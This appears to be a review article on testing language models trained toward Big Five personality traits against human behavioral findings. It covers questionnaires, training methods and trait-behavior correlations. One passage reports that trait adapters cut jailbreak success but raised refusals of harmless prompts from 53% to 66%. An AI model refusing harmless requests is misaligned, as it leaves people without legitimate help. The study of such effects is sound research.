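# Human behavioral correlates of the Big Five as tests of language model personality

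## The Big Five, criterion validity and trait-trained models

The Big Five are five broad dimensions on which people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists have measured how people high or low on each dimension behave, including how much they talk and how well they follow rules. Researchers now use these findings to test large language models trained toward a trait.

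Typically, a developer trains a model further to make it conscientious, then gives it a conscientiousness questionnaire, and the model scores near the maximum. Conscientious people tend to finish tasks, keep things in order and meet obligations. If the training changed more than the model's description of itself, the model might similarly work through the dull last part of a long job, or report a step it had skipped. But it might do neither and still pick "agree strongly" whenever an item mentions reliability.

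### The traits and their questionnaires

In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John (2017) divide each trait into three narrower traits called facets. They rename neuroticism "Negative Emotionality" and openness "Open-Mindedness", but most work on language models uses the older names.

| Trait | Facets | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability (wanting to engage with others), assertiveness (voicing opinions and goals), energy level | "Is talkative" |
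| Agreeableness | Compassion (concern for others' well-being), respectfulness (regard for others' rights, restraint of aggression), trust (thinking well of people in general) | "Has a forgiving nature" |
| Conscientiousness | Organization (preference for order), productiveness (work ethic and persistence), responsibility (meeting duties) | "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility (irritability and mood swings) | "Worries a lot" |
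| Openness | Intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination | "Is original, comes up with new ideas" |

Facets of the same trait can be only weakly related. Soto and John compared how 184 people rated themselves with how a peer rated them. Self-rated organization correlated .56 with the peer's rating of organization but only .27 with the peer's rating of responsibility. Even in people, then, being tidy is a fairly poor guide to being dependable, and training a model to format its answers neatly may not make it more dependable.

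Most work on language models uses one of two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) originally had 44 short phrases, and its revision, the BFI-2, has 60. The IPIP-NEO, drawn from a public collection of test items called the International Personality Item Pool, has 300 items in full and 120 in a common shorter version. For each BFI-2 item, the respondent picks a number from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Half the items describe the low end of the trait, such as "Sometimes behaves irresponsibly", and for these the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 to an item about persistence and 1 to the irresponsibility item therefore scores 4 and 5. The trait score is the average of twelve such item scores.

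The reversed items guard against yea-saying, because a respondent who strongly agrees with everything scores exactly 3. This matters for language models because some endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", as Lin (2027) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. A sample of 1,000 adults averaged 3.43 on the BFI-2 conscientiousness scale, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so the maximum score of 5 is about two standard deviations above the mean.

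Testing a model requires a slightly different procedure. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) put each item and its answer scale into a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. They counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its response. They also varied the instructions and added short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), which gave them 1,250 simulated respondents per model and enough variation to compute correlations.

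### Three kinds of validity and four kinds of data

A questionnaire score is useful only if it relates to other things in the right way. Psychologists usually check three such relations, and conscientiousness scores in people show all three.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait. In Soto and John's peer data, self-rated conscientiousness correlated .53 with peer-rated conscientiousness. Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure is unrelated to what it should not measure. The same self-ratings correlated at most .15, in either direction, with peer ratings of the other four traits. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts things outside the test that it should predict. For conscientiousness, the standard examples are school achievement and job performance.

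A criterion is an outside measure that trait scores should predict. It can be a report or an observed behavior, and the difference matters a good deal for models. Soto and John's criteria, such as hedonistic behavior or resistance to stress, came from participants' or peers' reports rather than from observation. Serapio-García and colleagues tested criterion validity in models by correlating IPIP-NEO scores with 11 other psychological tests, which the same models filled in. Strong correlations there show that a model's answers are consistent across questionnaires, but not whether the model acts on them. Predicting observed behavior is a harder test, for people as well as models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites human research in which broad traits predict specific task choices poorly.

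Personality psychology sorts its evidence by where it comes from. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, apply a standard four-way division to models:

- Self-report is what the individual states about itself. For a model, this means questionnaire answers.
- Informant report is what others state about the individual. A roommate can rate a student, and a human or a second model can rate a model's output (a judge rating).
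- Observed behavior is what the individual does. Psychologists have sampled people's daily sounds with audio recorders; for a software agent, the log of every step and tool call serves the same purpose.
- Life outcomes are the records an individual accumulates in the world, such as grades or a work history. The counterpart for a model is less clear. A record of completed jobs might qualify, though the software around the model shapes that record as well.

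Most studies of model personality rely on self-report because it takes few resources and is easy to scale. Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' self-reported Big Five scores and their behavior as agents, so a study's conclusion can depend on which of the two it measures.

### How developers give a model a trait

Persona prompting, the lightest method, describes a personality in the model's instructions and leaves its weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. Serapio-García and colleagues built such prompts from 104 trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity. Other researchers borrow descriptions from questionnaires, such as "You are the life of the party". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *BIG5-CHAT* that this description makes no sense for a language model, because it doesn't attend parties.

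In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of the wanted responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Li and colleagues wanted examples grounded in how people write, so they started from 846,304 Facebook posts by people with Big Five scores. They trained one generator per trait on these posts, and each generator wrote a high-trait and a low-trait reply for each of 10,000 social scenarios. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 per trait.

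Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The choice of rejected response affects what the model learns. Li and colleagues used a reply from the opposite end of the trait, so a highly open reply was paired with a closed-minded one. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used the untrained model's ordinary reply, so the model also learns any other differences between the two sources of replies.

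Both kinds of training often produce an adapter, a small set of added weights that holds the effect of the training. If $W$ is a weight matrix of the original model and $\Delta W$ the adapter's addition, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + s\,\Delta W$$

where $s$ is a scale that the developer can set afterwards. At $s = 0$ the original model returns, and a larger $s$ strengthens the trait. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), by Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, a negative $s$ even turned an adapter that amplified a trait into one that suppressed it. The same researchers trained a control adapter, with the same procedure and an instruction not to vary on any of the five traits. It still altered the model's behavior, so a comparison with the original model alone would credit the trait with some effects of the procedure.

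Activation steering changes a model's output while the model runs. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in the space of activations that tracks a trait, then add a multiple of it to push the output toward that trait. For *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), researchers had a model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, then searched for directions that matched the resulting scores. Experiments in *FATE-5* (2026) showed that using steering to control a trait more strongly can make dialogue less natural.

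Li and colleagues gave the BFI to models after prompting, fine-tuning and DPO. Their larger model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 4.4 on conscientiousness with no personality instruction. It scored 5.0 when told to be highly conscientious, and also after fine-tuning and after DPO. The scores therefore did not distinguish a sentence or two of instructions from training on thousands of dialogues, at least at the high end, where every method reached the maximum score. At the low end, the scores were 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5. The trained models also received the trait's name and level in their instructions during the test, so their scores reflect both the prompt and the weights.

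### Why a questionnaire is a weak check on trained self-description

The problem is worse when the training data contain self-descriptions. Suppose a developer trains a model on sentences like "I am highly organized" and then presents the BFI-2 item "Is systematic, likes to keep things in order". The item paraphrases the training text, so the model can agree with it by repeating what it learned to say about itself, even if training has not changed how it handles tasks.

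One can put this in terms of evidence. There are two hypotheses: the training changed the model's conduct broadly, or it changed only the self-description. What a high score contributes is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{broad change})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{self-description only})}$$

and when the test repeats the training material, both probabilities are close to 1. So is the ratio, and the score moves a reasonable observer hardly at all. A low score would be more informative, since it would suggest that the training had failed even on its own terms. The questionnaire is thus a fair check that the training took hold, and a poor check on how far it reached.

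Training and test items sometimes overlap completely. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 66 statements from the International Personality Item Pool. In their default version, the model learns to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to items such as "I insult people". *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy rather than the Big Five, fine-tunes models on questionnaire items paired with the most extreme answer. A high score on those same questionnaires would show only that the model had learned its training set.

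Holding some questionnaire items out of training is only a partial safeguard. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) split a questionnaire roughly in half, used one half with its answers in training and kept the other for the test. This rules out rote recall of the test items. But questionnaire designers write several items to measure the same facet, so the held-out half is close to a paraphrase of the training half.

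More often the overlap is in vocabulary. Maiya and colleagues start from about ten first-person assertions per character, which a teacher model acts out to produce the chosen responses for DPO. They then have the trained model write 10,000 reflections on itself, prompted by requests such as one for a biography covering its character, beliefs and values. They fine-tune it on these and on 2,000 conversations it has with itself. Baines and colleagues adapted this procedure to the Big Five. One line written for low conscientiousness describes an assistant that "scores low on the Self-Efficacy facet of Conscientiousness", as a test report would. They state that the procedure instills both acting like the trait and identifying with it. Because a questionnaire measures identification, they added judge ratings of the model's free text.

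Even a model with no trait training was probably trained on text that includes the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports stronger signs that the 44-item BFI was in models' training data than two of the three other inventories it compared, perhaps because so many papers and websites reproduce the BFI.

Human self-reports are less circular than those of a model trained on self-descriptions because people can draw on their own behavior, even though they also repeat what they have come to believe about themselves. A person who agrees that they finish tasks has years of finished and unfinished tasks to draw on, and the .53 correlation with peer ratings suggests that the answer partly tracks something other people can see. Under the causal standard Lin describes, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes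 in the attribute change the score. Training on self-descriptions can change a model's score without changing the attribute. For the same reason, Lin treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score, so evidence that the BFI is valid for people does not establish that it is valid for a model that can fill it in.

Training on self-descriptions can still change behavior. Merzouk and colleagues tested their adapters on harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The success rate of these attacks fell to near zero, although the 66 statements never mention such requests. A questionnaire could not have revealed this change. It is harder to tell whether the change is one of personality. Training a model to disagree may simply make it refuse more, and refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts also rose, from 53%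 to 66%.

Behavioral tests can also be too similar to the training data. Baines and colleagues' training prompts for conscientiousness include a question about how to stop missing deadlines at work, and their test prompts include one about a messy desk. A judge who rates the model's advice is therefore reading new text on a theme covered in training. Testing whether the model meets its own deadlines would be further from its training data.

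## What people high or low on each trait are observed to do

A behavioral test of a trained model needs a list of behaviors that go with the trait in people. Much of a list written from intuition will be right, but it will miss behaviors nobody would guess and include some obvious ones that have little evidence behind them. Psychologists have therefore studied everyday life through people's reports of specific acts, audio recordings, filmed conversations and counts of the words people use. Laboratory tasks are a separate source of evidence and have their own difficulties.

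### Reports of specific acts

Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, treat a trait as a summary of what someone has done. "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary performed more arrogant acts than people usually do. On this view the trait doesn't explain the acts. Saying that someone gave an order because she is dominant adds nothing to the observation that she often gives orders. Past acts can still be used to predict future ones, since a person who often took charge this week will probably do so next week.

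To count arrogant or dominant acts, a researcher first has to decide which acts qualify. Buss and Craik asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down five things those people had done that showed their dominance. Many students wrote adjectives such as "stubborn" instead. After removing these and the duplicates, Buss and Craik had 100 acts for each of six dispositions, including dominance. Panels of judges then rated how good an example each act was of its disposition. "I forbade her to leave the room" was in the most typical quarter for dominance, and "I walked ahead of everybody else" was in the least typical.

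The judges rated readily doing the dishes after dinner among the most typical acts of agreeableness, and arriving on time for a meeting among the least typical. They agreed less about this trait than about the other five dispositions, with average agreement between judges of .12, against .20 to .44 for the others. People apparently don't share a clear picture of what an agreeable person does, so a test of agreeableness that one researcher writes from imagination may look wrong to another.

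In *Act-frequency signatures of the Big Five*, Chapman and Goldberg started with 400 everyday acts, chosen for broad coverage without regard to any trait. People in a community sample reported how often they had done each act over the past year, and Chapman and Goldberg then looked for acts that correlated with each trait. Testing 400 acts against five traits gives 2,000 correlations, of which about 100 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore used a method from genetics that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flukes among the results that pass. This left 26 acts typical of intellect (their name for openness), 24 of extraversion, 13 of emotional stability, 9 of conscientiousness and 6 of agreeableness.

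Some of these acts fit the trait's definition. People low in emotional stability took tranquilizers more often, and people high in intellect read more poetry and went to the opera more. Others are harder to explain. According to *How our habits reveal our personalities*, a popular account of the findings, people high in intellect also ate spicy food at breakfast more often and swore more around others. The highest scorers were about twice as likely as others to have lounged around the house without clothes more than 15 times in the year, a habit that theories of openness don't predict and that a test designer would be unlikely to think of.

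Elleman and colleagues ran a similar analysis with 200 acts and listed the ten that correlated most strongly with each trait. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* gives the average of those ten correlations as .36 for extraversion, the highest of the five traits, and .18 for emotional stability, the lowest. Both averages are probably a bit too high, because choosing the ten largest of 200 correlations favors those inflated by chance. Some acts correlated with more than one trait. For example, people who planned parties tended to be both extraverted and agreeable.

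In *Beyond Traditional Measures of Personality with BISCUIT and BARE*, Elleman (2020) published a public-domain successor to these lists, the Behavioral Acts, Revised and Expanded (BARE) Inventory, whose items ask how often people do specific things. He compared 425 such items with 696 ordinary personality items as predictors of six outcomes, after removing items that restated the outcome. The best act items correlated .54 with how often people smoked, compared with .29 for the best ordinary items. For exercise, the correlations were .49 and .41. Ordinary items predicted overall stress better than act items did (.52 versus .35), which is unsurprising because ordinary items ask mostly about thoughts and feelings.

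Elleman argues from this that a person's pattern of behavior over a year is part of personality, so items about such patterns belong in the test. Psychologists have usually treated these patterns as a criterion instead. If he is right, a correlation between a trait questionnaire and an act report is partly agreement between two personality measures, which makes it weaker evidence of criterion validity than it looks.

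A simpler problem is that act reports are still self-reports. Someone who thinks of herself as cultured may remember going to the opera more often than she did. "How often did you read poetry last year?" is less prone to this error than "I value artistic experiences", but she answers both from the same memory and self-image.

### Audio recordings of daily life

*'Personality in Its Natural Habitat' Revisited* (Tackman, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) used sound recordings of daily life rather than participants' memories of what they had done. It pooled four samples, totaling 462 people, who wore an Electronically Activated Recorder for two to six days. This small device records 30 or 50 seconds of sound every 9 to 12 minutes, without the wearer knowing when, and captures between 5% and 10% of the waking day. Research assistants listened to the clips and marked 44 kinds of behavior, such as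 laughing, complaining or being in transit. They also transcribed the wearer's speech and ran the transcripts through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses a dictionary of almost 6,400 words and word stems to calculate the share of a text in each of many categories, such as anger words or pronouns.

In the recordings, more extraverted people spoke more words (a correlation of .28), spent more of their time talking (.20), gossiped more (.19) and laughed more (.14). Tackman and colleagues count a correlation of .10 as small, .20 as typical and .30 as large. By that standard, the only large effect was the .31 correlation between neuroticism and blaming others. For each trait, the significant correlations averaged between .11 and .16.

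Neuroticism had the most correlates (51), followed by extraversion (36), conscientiousness (28), openness (26) and agreeableness (22). To see how many would appear by chance, the researchers shuffled the trait scores among the participants 10,000 times and counted the significant correlations each time. They found about six per trait. Most of the 22 for agreeableness are therefore probably real, but perhaps a quarter are not, and the shuffling can't identify which. One of the most robust correlates of agreeableness was spending less time outdoors (−.17), which Tackman and colleagues can't explain.

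In the recordings, time spent talking correlated almost as strongly with neuroticism (.19) as with extraversion (.20). A researcher who measured only talking time could not tell which of the two traits was at work, so it has poor discriminant validity as a test of extraversion. People high in neuroticism also expressed more affection (.27) and spent more time with friends and acquaintances (.19). Tackman and colleagues suggest that they rely more on other people for emotional support.

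Facets of the same trait can relate differently to a behavior. Extraverts expressed anger or frustration more often (.16), even though extraversion is closely tied to good mood. The link came from the assertiveness facet, which correlated .18 with this behavior, while the activity facet, which covers energy and enthusiasm, correlated .01. Of the 64 differences the researchers found between facets of the same trait, 34 were between assertiveness and activity.

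Tackman and colleagues were following up a 2006 study in which Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker recorded 96 college students. They could test 20 of the earlier findings with a comparable measure, and eight replicated, usually with a smaller effect. Three of the four findings on extraversion replicated, but only one of the six on agreeableness did, which was that agreeable people swear less. The link between neuroticism and talking reversed, with neurotic students speaking fewer words in the earlier study and neurotic adults speaking more in the new one. The earlier study had also reported many differences between men and women, but none replicated. In the larger new sample, only 5% of the tests for gender differences were significant, which is about what chance would produce.

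The pooled data came from adults in a meditation trial, partners of breast cancer patients, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and older adults with an average age of 76. Tackman and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between these groups in the analysis because they wanted to describe a broad population. But if recently separated people are more neurotic than the other groups and also blame others more, the pooled correlation between neuroticism and blaming would rise even if the two were unrelated within each group. Group differences like this could partly explain the .31 correlation for blaming and some of the stranger results, such as neurotic people spending more time in transit (.26).

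Participants in three of the four samples wore the recorder only at weekends, so the clips contain little paid work. Conscientiousness probably shows most clearly at work, so its correlations may be too low.

### Filmed conversations

Audio recordings miss gestures and facial expressions. In *Behavioral Manifestations of Personality*, Funder and Sneed (1993) filmed 140 undergraduates in two social interactions each and coded 62 behaviors from every tape. They based the trait scores on descriptions from people who knew the students well, so no student supplied both the score and the behavior.

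Funder and Sneed then asked whether people know which behaviors reveal which trait. A separate group rated how informative each of the 62 behaviors was about each of the Big Five. Pairs of strangers watched the tapes and described the students' personalities. The group's ratings predicted which behaviors the strangers relied on. The ratings also came close to the behaviors' actual relevance, which Funder and Sneed measured by correlating each behavior with the acquaintances' descriptions.

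This result is more encouraging than the poor agreement about agreeable acts. Common sense about what a trait looks like is fairly accurate, at least in filmed conversations. It may not work on written text, where most of the 62 behaviors have no equivalent.

### Word use

Text is the one kind of human evidence that a language model can match directly, and there is a lot of it. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples totaling 85,724 people and correlated the Big Five with 52 LIWC word categories. The correlations with self-reported traits were weak. The strongest for each trait was between .08 and .14, and all 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variation in trait scores. These figures are already corrected upward for measurement error in the questionnaires.

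Most of the individual links make sense. Agreeable people used fewer anger words (−.14) and more positive ones (.10). Conscientious people swore less (−.11) and wrote slightly more about work (.08). Emotionally stable people used "I" less (−.10), and open people used more words of over six letters (.11). The best marker of extraversion was words about social life (.08). *A Meta-analysis of Linguistic Markers of Extraversion*, a separate analysis of 37 studies, put the link between extraversion and positive emotion words at .069, so it is about as certain as anything in this literature that the effect is tiny.

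Longer texts give somewhat stronger results. Blogs are a good source because people write them for years on subjects they choose. In a sample of 694 blogs, which averaged 115,423 words each, agreeableness correlated −.23 with anger words and −.21 with swearing. Open bloggers stood out mainly by their grammar, such as their more frequent use of articles ("a" and "the"), which correlated .20 with openness. Openness correlated negatively with 37 of the 66 word categories and positively with only four, which is surprising because curious people might be expected to write more about ideas, feelings and the senses.

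The setting can change how strongly a trait correlates with behavior. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that extraversion correlated .23 with the number of words people produced in speech but only .03 in writing. Talkativeness, the behavior most people would name first for an extravert, is therefore barely related to extraversion in writing. Conscientiousness correlated −.15 with anger words in informal language, such as social media posts, and −.05 in more formal language. Formal situations probably discourage everyone from writing angrily, so the trait makes less difference.

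As a joke, Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran their own manuscript through LIWC. A third of its words had more than six letters, which their results link to high openness. Any academic paper would score about the same, whoever wrote it. Word counts can indicate something about a writer only when compared with those of other people writing the same kind of text.

Word markers are also easy to find by chance, because a program that counts words in dozens of categories gives a researcher dozens of opportunities to find a spurious correlation. Martínez-Huertas, Moreno and colleagues (2022) tried and failed to confirm such markers in *A Failed Cross-Validation Study on the Relationship between LIWC Linguistic Indicators*, and they present the failure as an example of how poorly exploratory findings generalize. The half-successful replication of the recorder study also suggests that such findings generalize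 poorly.

People's word use correlates much more strongly with how others rate their personality than with how they rate themselves. Koutsoumpis and colleagues analyzed five samples, totaling 1,637 people, in which others had rated the writer's or speaker's personality. The strongest correlations ranged from .18 to .39, and the word categories explained 38.5% of the variation in the ratings. People who swore more were rated as less agreeable, with a correlation of −.39 for observers' ratings and −.10 for people's own. The observer figures are imprecise (the plausible range for the −.39 runs from −.07 to −.71), but the gap between observer and self-ratings is wide for every trait.

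Word use correlated with both the person's own trait score and the observers' ratings in only 20 of the 260 combinations of trait and word category. Koutsoumpis and colleagues call these 20 the kernel of truth in judging personality from text. They include swearing, anger words and negative emotion words, which are linked to both low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. These three categories are therefore the best-supported markers of either trait, but they are a poor way to tell the two apart.

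### Rule-following, punctuality and tidiness

The evidence that conscientious people keep to rules, arrive on time and leave things in order in everyday life is patchier than one would expect. Developers who train a model to be conscientious usually have behaviors like these in mind.

The most direct source is the Behavioral Indicators of Conscientiousness, a questionnaire that Jackson and colleagues published in 2010 to measure what conscientious people do, separately from what they think and feel. They checked its answers against daily diaries in which people counted their conscientious acts. Its eleven subscales include organization, cleanliness, impulsivity and antisocial behavior. The antisocial subscale has 23 items about misconduct in daily life, such as breaking the rules of a game, and respondents rate how often they do each.

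People who scored higher on this rule-breaking subscale tended to be less industrious, less organized and less able to control impulses, as expected. But *Sex dimorphic cortical brain volumes associated with antisocial behavior in young adults*, a brain-imaging study that used the subscale, also reported a correlation of −.45 with agreeableness. That is stronger than any correlation in the recorder study, perhaps partly because both scores came from questionnaires. A model that follows rules might therefore be showing agreeableness as much as conscientiousness. The imaging study also dropped eight of the 23 items because Chinese students rarely drink during working hours or swear at a boss. Because people can break only the rules that apply to them, a list of violations written for one group may fit another badly.

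Observation only indirectly supports the idea that conscientious people follow rules. In the recordings, they swore less (−.17) and spent less time drunk (−.15), which Tackman and colleagues interpreted as respect for social norms. But neither behavior is against the rules in most places where adults socialize. Conscientious participants also blamed others less (−.19) and used fewer words for negative emotions (−.18), so the overall pattern fits restraint at least as well as rule-following.

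Tidiness has somewhat better support. Soto and John found that people's ratings of how organized they were agreed well with a peer's ratings, and earlier research cited by Tackman and colleagues found reliable traces of personality in people's bedrooms and workplaces. Tidiness is easier to verify than most behavior because researchers can inspect a room afterwards. The recordings add only a few verbal habits. People who scored high on order, the facet that covers neatness and care, used more words for quantities and certainty than people who scored high on self-discipline.

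Punctuality has the least evidence of the three. Recordings of 30 seconds every 12 minutes don't show whether the wearer was late. Buss and Craik's students listed arriving on time as an act of agreeableness, and the judges considered it a marginal example. Conscientiousness was not among the six dispositions in that study, so the students could not have listed punctuality under it. Conscientious people are plausibly punctual, but anyone who uses punctuality as a criterion for a trained model is relying mostly on the trait's definition rather than on measured behavior.

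### The correlates by trait

The table lists the main correlates that have a published effect size. "More" and "less" describe people high on the trait. Figures from Tackman and colleagues are correlations with recorded behavior and speech. Figures from Koutsoumpis and colleagues are averages across samples, corrected for error in the trait scores. Their published results are for emotional stability, so the directions are reversed here to describe neuroticism.

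| Trait | Behavior | Direction | Effect size | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Words spoken | More | .28 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Extraversion | Expressing affection | More | .22 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Extraversion | Time spent talking | More | .20 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Extraversion | Gossiping | More | .19 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Extraversion | Laughing | More | .14 | Tackman and colleagues |
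| Extraversion | Words about social life | More | .08 | Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Extraversion | Length of written text | More | .03 | Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | Breaking rules (own report) | Less | .45 | *Sex dimorphic cortical brain volumes associated with antisocial behavior in young adults* |
| Agreeableness | Anger words in blogs | Less | .23 | Sample of 694 blogs |
| Agreeableness | Time outdoors | Less | .17 | Tackman and colleagues |
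| Agreeableness | Anger words | Less | .14 | Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | Expressing gratitude | More | .13 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | Swearing in speech | Less | .11 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Eating and drinking (no alcohol) | More | .22 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Time in transit | Less | .21 | Tackman and colleagues |
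| Conscientiousness | Blaming others | Less | .19 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Swearing in speech | Less | .17 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Time spent drunk | Less | .15 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Words about achievement in blogs | More | .14 | Sample of 694 blogs |
| Conscientiousness | Substantive conversation | More | .13 | Tackman and colleagues |
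| Conscientiousness | Words about work | More | .08 | Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Blaming others | More | .31 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Expressing affection | More | .27 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Expressing anger or frustration | More | .23 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Swearing in speech | More | .22 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Time spent talking | More | .19 | Tackman and colleagues |
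| Neuroticism | Complaining | More | .17 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Use of "I" | More | .10 | Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
| Openness | Articles in blogs | More | .20 | Sample of 694 blogs |
| Openness | Words about the present | Less | .19 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Openness | Personal pronouns | Less | .16 | Tackman and colleagues |
| Openness | Words of over six letters | More | .11 | Koutsoumpis and colleagues |
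| Openness | Yawning | Less | .11 | Tackman and colleagues |

The trait with the most visible correlates differs between act reports and recordings. Openness ranked first in Chapman and Goldberg's act reports but fourth in the recordings, where 88% of its correlates were features of language. People can easily report an evening at the opera at the end of the year, but it is unlikely to fall within a few recorded weekends. Neuroticism rose from third in the act reports to first in the recordings. Much of its everyday expression consists of complaints and angry remarks, which the recorder picks up but people may forget or prefer not to mention.

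Extraversion ranked second by both methods, and more of its early findings were replicated, so it is probably the safest trait for comparing a model with people. Conscientiousness ranked in the middle, but its two largest recorded correlates are eating and avoiding travel, which are unsuitable for testing a trained model.

Agreeableness came last both times. This may be partly because many agreeable acts need an occasion. For example, Buss and Craik's students named forgiving an acquaintance who had spread a false rumor, and even a very forgiving person may go a year without the opportunity.

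## How strongly traits predict behavior in people

Nearly all the correlations from recordings and word counts fell below .30, roughly what psychologists expect when they compare a questionnaire with observed behavior. Trait scores correlate more strongly, at about .4 to .6, with people's own ratings of how they were acting, averaged over many occasions. A trained model that matches its trait only loosely on any one task may therefore be behaving much as people do.

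### Mischel's limit and Epstein's reply

Walter Mischel set off a long dispute in 1968 with *Personality and Assessment*, a review of the evidence that traits predict behavior. He proposed the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that he repeatedly found between questionnaire scores and almost any measure other than another questionnaire. Funder (2009) notes in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that Nisbett raised the upper limit to .40 in 1980. Even at .40, a trait accounts for only 16% of the variation in a behavior (the square of the correlation).

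Mischel also reviewed studies of whether people behave consistently across situations. In the best-known study, from the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat in several settings. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that, across such studies, behavior in one situation correlated with behavior in another at no more than about .3 to .4. The most talkative guest at a party is thus unlikely to be the most talkative student in a seminar. Mischel later wrote that researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong places because they assumed that people keep the same rank order on a trait across situations.

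Correlations of this size are more useful than they sound. Suppose half of a group is above average on a trait and half the group does some behavior. If the two are unrelated, guessing the behavior from the trait is right 50% of the time. The guess is right 65% of the time at a correlation of .30, and 70% at .40. Funder adds that some of social psychology's best-known demonstrations of the power of situations have effects of about the same size. Having many causes also limits how strongly a behavior can correlate with each one. If ten independent causes contributed equally to how punctual someone was on a given day, each would correlate only .32 with punctuality (1 divided by the square root of 10), even with perfect measurement.

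Seymour Epstein's 1979 reply criticized how researchers measured behavior. They routinely compared a long questionnaire with one act on one day, although no psychologist would measure conscientiousness with a single question. Epstein had people keep daily records of their feelings and behavior. One day's records predicted another's poorly, but averages over a couple of weeks were very stable. In a later paper, Epstein concluded that single items of behavior tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure something as broad as a trait.

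Two formulas show how much averaging should help. Both use reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people. If one occasion of behavior has reliability $r_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ occasions:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

The attenuation formula then gives the correlation a researcher can expect to observe:

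$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the trait and the behavior would have if both were measured without chance error, $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the questionnaire, and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the behavior measure.

Suppose the true correlation is .50, the questionnaire's reliability is .80 and behavior on a single occasion has a reliability of .20. The expected correlation for one occasion is .50 × √(.80 × .20), or .20, the bottom of Mischel's range. Averaging behavior over twenty occasions raises its reliability to 4 / 4.8, or .83, and the expected correlation to .41.

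| Occasions averaged | Reliability of the behavior | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

Most of the gain in the correlation comes from the early occasions. After twenty occasions, the main limit is measurement error in the questionnaire, and adding more occasions cannot raise the correlation above .45. The relation between trait and behavior is the same in every row, so Mischel's figure and a much higher one can both be correct for the same people.

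These numbers give a rough expectation for a trained model. A person who scores two standard deviations above the mean on a trait should, on average, exceed the mean on the behavior by twice the correlation, measured in standard deviations. The maximum BFI-2 score for conscientiousness is about two standard deviations above the adult mean. Someone with that score should, on average, be .4 standard deviations above the mean on a single conscientious act (about the 66th percentile) and .8 above it over twenty acts (about the 79th). A model with the maximum questionnaire score that behaved only a little more conscientiously than the typical person on one task would therefore fit the human pattern fairly well.

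The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the occasions are interchangeable and that chance affects each one separately. Twenty meetings with the same boss mostly show how someone behaves with that boss, so the formula would overstate how well their average measures the person's behavior in general. Averaging also hides consistent differences in how a person behaves across situations, such as being quiet at work and sociable at home. Mischel came to see these "if... then" patterns as the core of personality. But Funder cites a 2008 study by Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff in which individual patterns had a stability of only about .30, compared with around .80 for people's average behavior.

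### Variation from hour to hour

If Epstein is right, people should look erratic from moment to moment but steady from week to week. Researchers have tested this with experience sampling, in which people carry a device that prompts them several times a day to report what they are doing or feeling. Fleeson's participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each of the five traits described their current behavior. A few weeks of these reports show how often each person acted at each level of each trait.

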